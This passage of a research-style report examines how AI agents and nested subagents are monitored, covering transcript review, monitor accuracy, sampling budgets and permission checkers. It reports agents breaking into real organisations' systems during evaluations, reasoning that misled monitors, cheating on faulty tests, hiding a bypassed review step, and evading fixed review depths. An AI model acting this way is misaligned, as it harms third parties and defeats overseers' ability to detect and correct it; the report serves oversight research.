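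Checking the final state doesn't replace reading the transcript. It would pass every corrupt success that Cao and colleagues counted, since the benchmark had by definition accepted those results. A transcript can also omit things that appear only in the system's own records. For example, if a tool secretly copies private data into a log, kernel-level evidence may be the only sign of it.

Sometimes the missing information is about the organisation rather than the computer. An agent might send a contract to a client at the user's request, unaware that the legal department had put that client's files on hold. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies actions like this, which look proper in the agent's context but break a policy because of facts stored elsewhere. The models broke the policy in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. Across about 600 runs, the paper's checker, Sentinel,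 raised five false alarms and missed 37 violations. The published scores imply that it caught 267 of 304 violations, or 88%. A monitor that read only the agent's transcript could not have reliably told these violations from similar harmless actions.

### What Anthropic found in its cyber evaluations

A large real-world example is Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity evaluations, which began on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic decided to look for similar cases.

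*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of exercises in which a model attacks a fictional target to find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Anthropic found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The prompt had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

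In four of the runs, Claude attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published a malicious package that ran on 15 real systems. In the last, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victim organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed either. A score recording whether Claude found the flag would not have revealed the incidents. Once Anthropic started looking, it identified all three by the next day.

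In its first review, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic later reported that they included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's systems. The model had accidentally made its real target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for quitting didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

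Anthropic then searched much more widely.

| Review | Transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First review, July | 141,006 runs | Three incidents in six runs |
| Set missed by the first search | Number not published | A fourth incident, in one run |
| Wider scan, first stage | About 481 million | 9.2 million flagged for signs of internet access |
| Wider scan, second stage | 9.2 million reviewed by Claude | The same four incidents and none of similar or greater severity |

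The wider scan included subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Its first stage searched for simple signs such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which reduced the material for Claude to read by 98%.

The first review missed the fourth incident because its transcript wasn't in the set that Anthropic searched. Reading the other 141,006 runs more carefully wouldn't have found it. The wider scan found all four incidents again, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, so this is weak evidence of how well the scan would find something unfamiliar.

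The case shows that serious harm can go unnoticed in stored transcripts for months if nobody reads them, and that a list of what to read also needs checking. It can't show how often shallow review fails, because Anthropic didn't give reviewers the same runs with and without the transcripts.

### When more text makes a monitor worse

Another monitor in the misuse benchmark read the whole conversation but judged the combined intent of the tasks instead of the agent's current action. It detected split tasks very well, with an AUROC of 0.96. On hidden instructions, it scored 0.52, little better than guessing, while the monitor that read only one message scored 0.92.

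The explanation is that the harmless transcripts contained the same hidden instructions as the harmful ones, but the agent ignored them. A monitor that looks for harmful content will find it in both. At its strictest setting, this monitor still flagged 63% of the harmless transcripts. When it read the same conversation but judged the agent's action instead, its AUROC rose to 0.985, so the extra text was useful for judging what the agent did.

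Selecting the relevant text worked about as well as reading everything. In one version, a model first picked out quotations from the conversation, and a second step scored only those. This method caught 93.2% of split tasks, and its first alarm was well timed in 49.5% of cases. The monitor that judged actions using the full conversation caught 94.3%, and its first alarm was well timed in 43.3% of cases. The method comes from Arike and colleagues' research on sabotage, which found that monitors often do better when they see less. Selection could matter even more in long runs, since some monitors that do well on short transcripts do little better than chance on long ones.

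More context also lowered accuracy in one of Advani's AppWorld tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.37 when given only the sequence of calls, 0.29 when also given the task, and 0.27 when given a checklist. A score below 0.50 means it tended to rank cases in the wrong order. It seems to have treated long, complex sequences of calls as evidence of success, and the extra information didn't correct this.

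The text a monitor reads can also mislead it. In the incident with the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic later ran new offline monitors that read the model's reasoning in the incident transcripts. They caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

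Human readers had drawn a similar conclusion. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, the company said it should not have relied only on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what it believed.

In that investigation, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, without the model's earlier reasoning, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

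The comparison is imperfect because the copies had to answer a direct question that the original model had often ignored. It still suggests that a monitor could judge the tool results before seeing what the agent wrote about them. Auto mode's classifier already leaves out the agent's prose, and it did worse when Anthropic added that prose along with the tool results.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from a monitor sometimes removes the best evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked the company with the same name as its target, wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real. A monitor could judge the actions and tool results before reading the reasoning, which would let it use such admissions without the agent's account shaping its first judgment.

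### How well people read transcripts

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to compare the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price, so it guessed. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

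The second study tested three ways of summarising a transcript. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which it can even when a detail such as a price is wrong.

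The researchers then built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. In the third study, each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
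| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

Based on counts calculated from the published averages, the new display didn't help participants catch any more errors. Accuracy improved entirely because participants no longer rejected two correct answers. They worked faster but were also more confident when they were wrong.

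These results are uncertain because there were only 12 participants. The confidence interval for the increase in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for overall confidence includes zero. Participants could also use a browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

Still, the display could easily mislead people because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the higher confidence. A monitoring tool could avoid the problem by showing a tick only after an independent check.

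Outside a study, people may not open the transcript at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents for their work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it was running, and most never deliberately looked at its reasoning. They put more effort into reviewing the result, but relied on shortcuts:

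- treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did
- taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct
- skimming the code, explanations and summaries for anything odd
- trusting the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The first two are risky because, as the studies described earlier found, agents often drop planned steps and some cheat to pass faulty tests.

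The developers had understandable reasons for these habits. Some found an agent's code harder to review than their own because they hadn't thought through the problem by writing the code themselves. They also had to review it again after each fix, in case the agent had changed other parts. Some were happy to let the agent run without much scrutiny when they were building prototypes. One developer did read and approve every line, because colleagues depended on knowing exactly what the code did.

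Dhanorkar and colleagues held the interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to rely on a quick look at the result. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the same quick look would leave much more work unread.

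## How deep should inspection go, and where should it stop?

A small model can read all six transcripts of the 150-call run for about three cents, so a monitoring team can often afford to read everything once. Careful review costs more, whether a strong model judges each action in context or a person spends five minutes on each alarm. The team has to decide which calls to review carefully and what to do about the rest.

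### Thirty reads for 150 calls

Suppose five of the 150 calls are harmful, and a team can carefully review 30. Thirty of the calls are consequential, meaning they delete, send or publish something, or start another agent. (Under the narrower definition used earlier, only five were consequential.) The team could choose which 30 to review in several ways.

| Where the team looks | Harmful calls found | What it misses |
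|---|---|---|
| From the top down to a fixed depth | All five if the orchestrator made them, none if the bottom subagent did | Anything below the cut-off |
| Random calls | At least one with 68% probability, all five with 0.02% | Most one-off harms |
| The 30 consequential calls | All five if they belong to the listed types, none if they don't | False claims, harmful edits, reading of private files |
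| Transcripts with a suspicious summary | All five if one subagent made them and its summary looks wrong | Harm that the summary leaves out |
| The state of the system afterwards | Any that left a visible change | Changes later reversed, data copied elsewhere, correct results reached by forbidden means |

If 5 of 150 calls are harmful and 30 are sampled at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one harmful call is 1 − C(145, 30) ÷ C(150, 30), or 68%, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. On average, the sample includes one of the five. These odds don't depend on how deep the harmful calls are, which is the main advantage of random sampling over a fixed cut-off. A fixed cut-off is also easy to predict, so an agent trying to avoid review could delegate the work to a level below it.

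Summaries work best when the monitor writes one for each transcript. If the team instead relies on what the agents report to each other, evidence from the bottom subagent must pass through two hand-offs. It would reach the top 64% of the time if each hand-off had an 80% chance of preserving it.

Checking the system's state uses none of the 30 reads. A database query can reveal a missing record no matter which agent deleted it. But the team has to know what to query, and an agent may have hidden what it did, like the one described earlier that restored a review requirement after bypassing it.

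Reading consequential calls looks like the best use of the budget if the team's list of them is right. Reserving part of the budget for random reads protects against errors in the list. In the first three rows below, the random reads come from the 120 calls not on the list.

| Reads from the list | Random reads | Harm on the list: at least one found | Harm on the list: all five found | Harm off the list: at least one found |
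|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 25 | 5 | Almost 100% | 37% | 19% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.8% | 11% | 36% |
| 0 | 30 (from all 150) | 68% | 0.02% | 68% |

Moving five reads to random calls greatly reduces the chance of finding all five harmful calls at once, but finding one is reason enough to open the rest of the run. The random reads also give the team a 19% chance of noticing a kind of harm that nobody put on the list, and an 89% chance of noticing it at least once if the same fault occurs in ten runs. Without random reads, that chance is zero however many runs the team reviews.

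Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, recommend a similar mix for a different purpose. Independent auditors would test whether staff at AI companies understand the research that AI does for them. The auditors would choose some pieces of work because they showed signs of risk, and others at random to help the company track trends. If staff would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 1%, the same chance would require 459 audits.

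### A test of triggered review

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, measured what a team loses by reviewing only selected actions. Their system checks each action against fixed rules before the agent carries it out. Some rules also cover earlier steps, for example to catch an agent that has read sensitive data and is about to send something out. When a rule matches, a language model reads the agent's recent records and judges the action. The same model had already refined the rules and its own audit instructions on separate development runs.

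The researchers replayed 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| What the model audited | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Actions chosen by the refined rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |
| Actions chosen by the original rule | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |

The refined rules cut token use by 69% and halved false alarms, but lowered the detection rate by about nine percentage points. The original rule selected any action that could change something or send information out, much like the plan of reading every consequential call. It did badly even though it sent most actions to the auditor, so the auditor's generic instructions were probably a bigger cause than the actions the rule skipped.

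Ten unsafe runs raised an alarm only when the model audited every action. In five, the refined rules had skipped the revealing step: a package upgrade, a Python call missing from the keyword list, a final report and two browser clicks. The log recorded the clicks by number, without the button's text, so no rule could have detected what the agent clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor received the relevant actions but rated them too leniently.

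These results may not carry over to other runs. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which two separate safety labels agreed, which removed many borderline cases. The system flagged 24.2% of safe runs in another set, which was used to check the refined rules before the final test. In two simulated multi-agent systems, it caught all 20 attacks while using over 80% fewer tokens. But the harmless runs in those simulations contained almost nothing that could trigger the rules, so savings in a busy company would probably be smaller.

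### Is checking the outcome enough?

Many developers judge agents by results, and for much of their work this is reasonable. Someone who asks for a bug fix, for example, mainly wants the bug gone. Cao and colleagues note that widely used benchmarks for coding, web browsing and customer service mostly score whether the agent reached the right end state.

Process checks can also penalise conduct that harms nobody. *Willful Disobedience* describes an airline customer with seven reservations who suspected that some were mistakes. The agent found the clashes and cancelled the two flights the customer chose, and the refunds went through. *Willful Disobedience* still faults the agent for remarking that the new itinerary made more sense and for writing to the customer while calling a tool, though few customers would mind either.

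The agent also never looked up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations. This made no difference here, but tools sometimes fail without an error message, and an agent with this habit will eventually report a cancellation that never happened. An outcome check can catch that failure when it occurs, but a process check can reveal the habit beforehand.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more strongly for examining the process. It says that people need to supervise agents during a run because reviewing outputs can't reliably catch errors, some of which are damaging or irreversible. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of customer-service tasks, depending on the type of service. When a success also had to be free of procedural violations, the figure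 was 0% for every type. That result probably reflects the strictness of the rules as well as the model's behaviour, so it doesn't measure how often the agent did something harmful.

The two views conflict less if the depth of inspection depends on what an agent could affect. If it writes code in a sealed environment with good tests, nearly everything that matters will show up in the result. If it can read customer records or send messages, it can do harm without changing the result, so someone has to examine the process.

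### How financial auditors choose

Auditors of large companies face a similar problem. A group may have hundreds of subsidiaries, and nobody can examine each one fully before giving an opinion on the combined accounts. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) sets out how to choose which ones to examine fully.

The auditor divides the group into components, such as subsidiaries, branches or business functions, and decides where to do audit work. The standard sets no fixed depth or percentage. It lists reasons to look closely at a component, and most of these reasons have a rough equivalent for agents.

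| Reason to examine a component | Possible equivalent for a subagent |
|---|---|
| It is new or has changed significantly | It uses a new model, tool or skill |
| It has significant transactions outside normal business | It runs commands that similar subagents rarely run |
| Its figures fluctuate abnormally | It makes far more calls or opens far more files than usual |
| Earlier audits found errors or weak controls | Earlier runs with the same setup produced false reports |

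The standard also covers groups with many components that are too small to matter individually but are important together. If the components share the same controls, the auditor may be able to test those controls centrally. Otherwise, the auditor examines selected components, and the IAASB suggests making the selection partly unpredictable to help detect fraud. Similarly, a team with a thousand subagents that have the same instructions and permissions could test the shared setup once and read a random selection of transcripts.

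Small errors can also add up, so the auditor has to use a lower error threshold for each component than for the whole group. Thresholds for monitoring agents need the same adjustment. A company might want to know about any run that exports at least 100 customer records. If its monitor applies that limit to each agent separately, the six agents in the 150-call run could export 99 records each, or 594 in total, without triggering an alarm.

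The comparison with auditing has limits. Auditors look for errors large enough to matter to the accounts, usually after the accounting period has ended. An agent can do serious harm by deleting a single folder, and the monitor may need to respond within seconds. Auditors of subsidiaries also have to meet independence rules. A subagent reporting on its own work isn't independent, so its report is closer to a subsidiary's own accounts than to an audit of them.

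### When to stop

A team should open an object if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

p × L × d > c,

where p is the chance that the object reveals harm, L is the loss, d is the chance that reading it prevents the loss, and c is the cost of reading.

If a harm could cause a $1,000 loss and finding it gives a 50% chance of preventing that loss, spending $5 worth of a person's time on a transcript is justified only when the chance of finding harm is at least 1%. A small model can read the bottom subagent's transcript for about 0.6 cents, which lowers the required chance to about one in 83,000. Nobody knows the actual chance precisely, but the gap between these two thresholds is large enough to support a simple policy in which a cheap model reads nearly everything and people read what it flags, plus a random share.

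Depth doesn't appear in the formula. A subagent three levels down that can delete customer data deserves more attention than one directly under the orchestrator that can only search public documentation. Timing affects the result through d. Once an agent has sent an email, reading the attachment can't prevent that disclosure, though it may help prevent the next one.

The monitor can also reasonably stop at duplicates and package versions it has already reviewed. But if it stops because it has run out of time or money, the remaining objects may still contain harm.

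### What to do with an unread object

When a monitor reaches its limit, the team can block the action that depends on the unread object, hold it for a person to review, or allow it and record what the monitor didn't read. The choice should depend mainly on whether someone can undo the action.

| Pending action | Can someone undo it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file under version control | Yes, cheaply | Pass, record the gap and review the file later |
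| Changing a live setting or cancelling a job | Partly, or at a cost | Hold for a person |
| Sending an unopened attachment to an outsider, or deleting data that has no backup | No | Block until the monitor can check what the action affects |

*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for auditing agents' runs, provides a useful starting list for the last row. It covers only failures with serious consequences, such as unauthorised disclosure, mistaken payments and destructive operations.

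Blocking every action that involves an unread object would be safer but disruptive. If the monitor can't read 2% of objects, a run with 13 objects has a 23% chance of containing at least one that it can't read. The company would interrupt nearly a quarter of such runs, and an attacker could stop its work by planting unreadable files.

Passing everything the monitor can't read is worse, because harmful material may be harder to read than ordinary material. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the AI provider's safety filter sometimes refused to process an audit request. With the refined rules, this happened in 14 unsafe runs and one safe run. One task asked the agent to take screenshots "silently" every few seconds, and the audit went through only after the researchers removed that word. They counted each refusal as an alarm, which accounted for 14 of the system's 59 correct detections.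 If they had ignored refusals, measured detection could have fallen from 72.8% to as low as 55.6%.

Holding an action for a person to review helps only if that person can respond usefully. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), the person needs to be able to inspect the evidence, reject or change the plan, pause the agent, revoke its credentials and restore a safe state. An approval button provides very little of this. If nobody is available, the action should stay on hold while the agent continues with other work.

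A recorded gap also needs a deadline, because a developer can easily reverse a code change an hour after the agent makes it, but not after other people have built on it for a month. The team should report the gap with the run's final verdict. Similarly, IAASB requires auditors to tell the people in charge of a company about any significant restrictions on the auditors' access. If management's restrictions would prevent an auditor from forming an opinion, the auditor must withdraw where the law allows, or state that no opinion is possible.

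### Limiting what nested agents can do

Limiting what agents can do also reduces how much a team needs to read. If the subagent at the bottom of the 150-call run can only read certain files and has no network access, none of its 30 calls can delete or send anything. The team still has to check whether its answer is right and whether another agent acts on a bad one, but it can rule out many kinds of harm without opening the transcript.

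Fixed permissions are too coarse for some tasks. For example, an agent may need to send a supplier some files but not confidential ones. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The checker works out what the call would change and blocks the call if the result would break a policy. To do this, it tracks where sensitive information goes. A copy of a sensitive file counts as sensitive, and so does a file merged from two others if either was sensitive.

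The difficulty is that software can't always tell whether a file is sensitive. In the researchers' example, file A has a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B has a 20% chance. An agent runs A through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time, merges the result with B and tries to send the merged file to a supplier. If the three risks are independent, the chance of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, then 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

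But the risks may be related. The redaction tool might fail only on files that are sensitive, and B might be sensitive only in cases where the redacted file is clean. The worst case is then

min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3.

A company that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would let this one through under the first calculation and stop it under the second. Calculating the exact worst case becomes too slow as a run grows, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it.

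In tests on recorded runs from two agent benchmarks, at three risk thresholds, the approximation blocked every action it should have blocked, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct. The average check took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. A method that assumed independence missed up to 40% of the violations. These are good results for the approximation, but the correct answers came from solving the same model exactly, on small problems with randomly generated probabilities. The tests therefore don't show how well the model describes what real agents do.

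The approach also works poorly on long runs. When nobody knows how the risks are related, the worst-case estimate can climb to 100% even if each risk is small. For example, if an agent merges files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the estimate reaches 30% after 15 files and 100% after 50. The checker would then block almost every transfer or keep sending them to a person for approval, and that person would probably start approving requests without reading them.

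Scripts are another obstacle, because the checker needs an advance description of what each tool does to the information it handles, and agents often write a new script and run it immediately. Solko-Breslin and colleagues regard such scripts as impossible to model beforehand, and suggest generating the descriptions automatically as future work.

They don't discuss subagents. A single checker could follow information across every agent in a run, but hand-offs would make this harder because agents rewrite what they read. The contract-based checker in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* traces information by matching exact values, so it can't follow a value that a model has rephrased. If a subagent reads a confidential document and returns a summary, such a checker might treat the summary as new, harmless text. Marking everything that subagent returns as sensitive would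 prevent this but block more legitimate work. Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with policies that could only get stricter at each hand-off.

Permission limits are most useful for rules that can be stated exactly in software, such as "this agent may not send email". They are less useful for judging whether an email is misleading, so a monitor still has to read some of the agent's work.

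### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A coding agent isn't high-risk simply because it is an agent.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations that use these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are in use, including by overriding or stopping them. Those people must also be able to understand a system's capabilities and limitations, though Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is enough.

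None of these duties applies yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set new dates.

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

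The EU AI Act's articles on logging and oversight don't mention subagents. An amendment to the Act lists "Agentic AI" among the codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this creates no duty to monitor nested agents. The logging and oversight duties apply to the system as a whole, so they probably cover the actions of any subagents inside it. However, the Act doesn't explicitly require a company to keep every subagent's transcript or link it to the agent that started the subagent. The European Commission could clarify this in the guidelines it must issue on these articles.

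Claude Code deletes subagent transcripts after 30 days by default, so a company that uses it within a high-risk system would probably have to change that setting or keep the required logs elsewhere.
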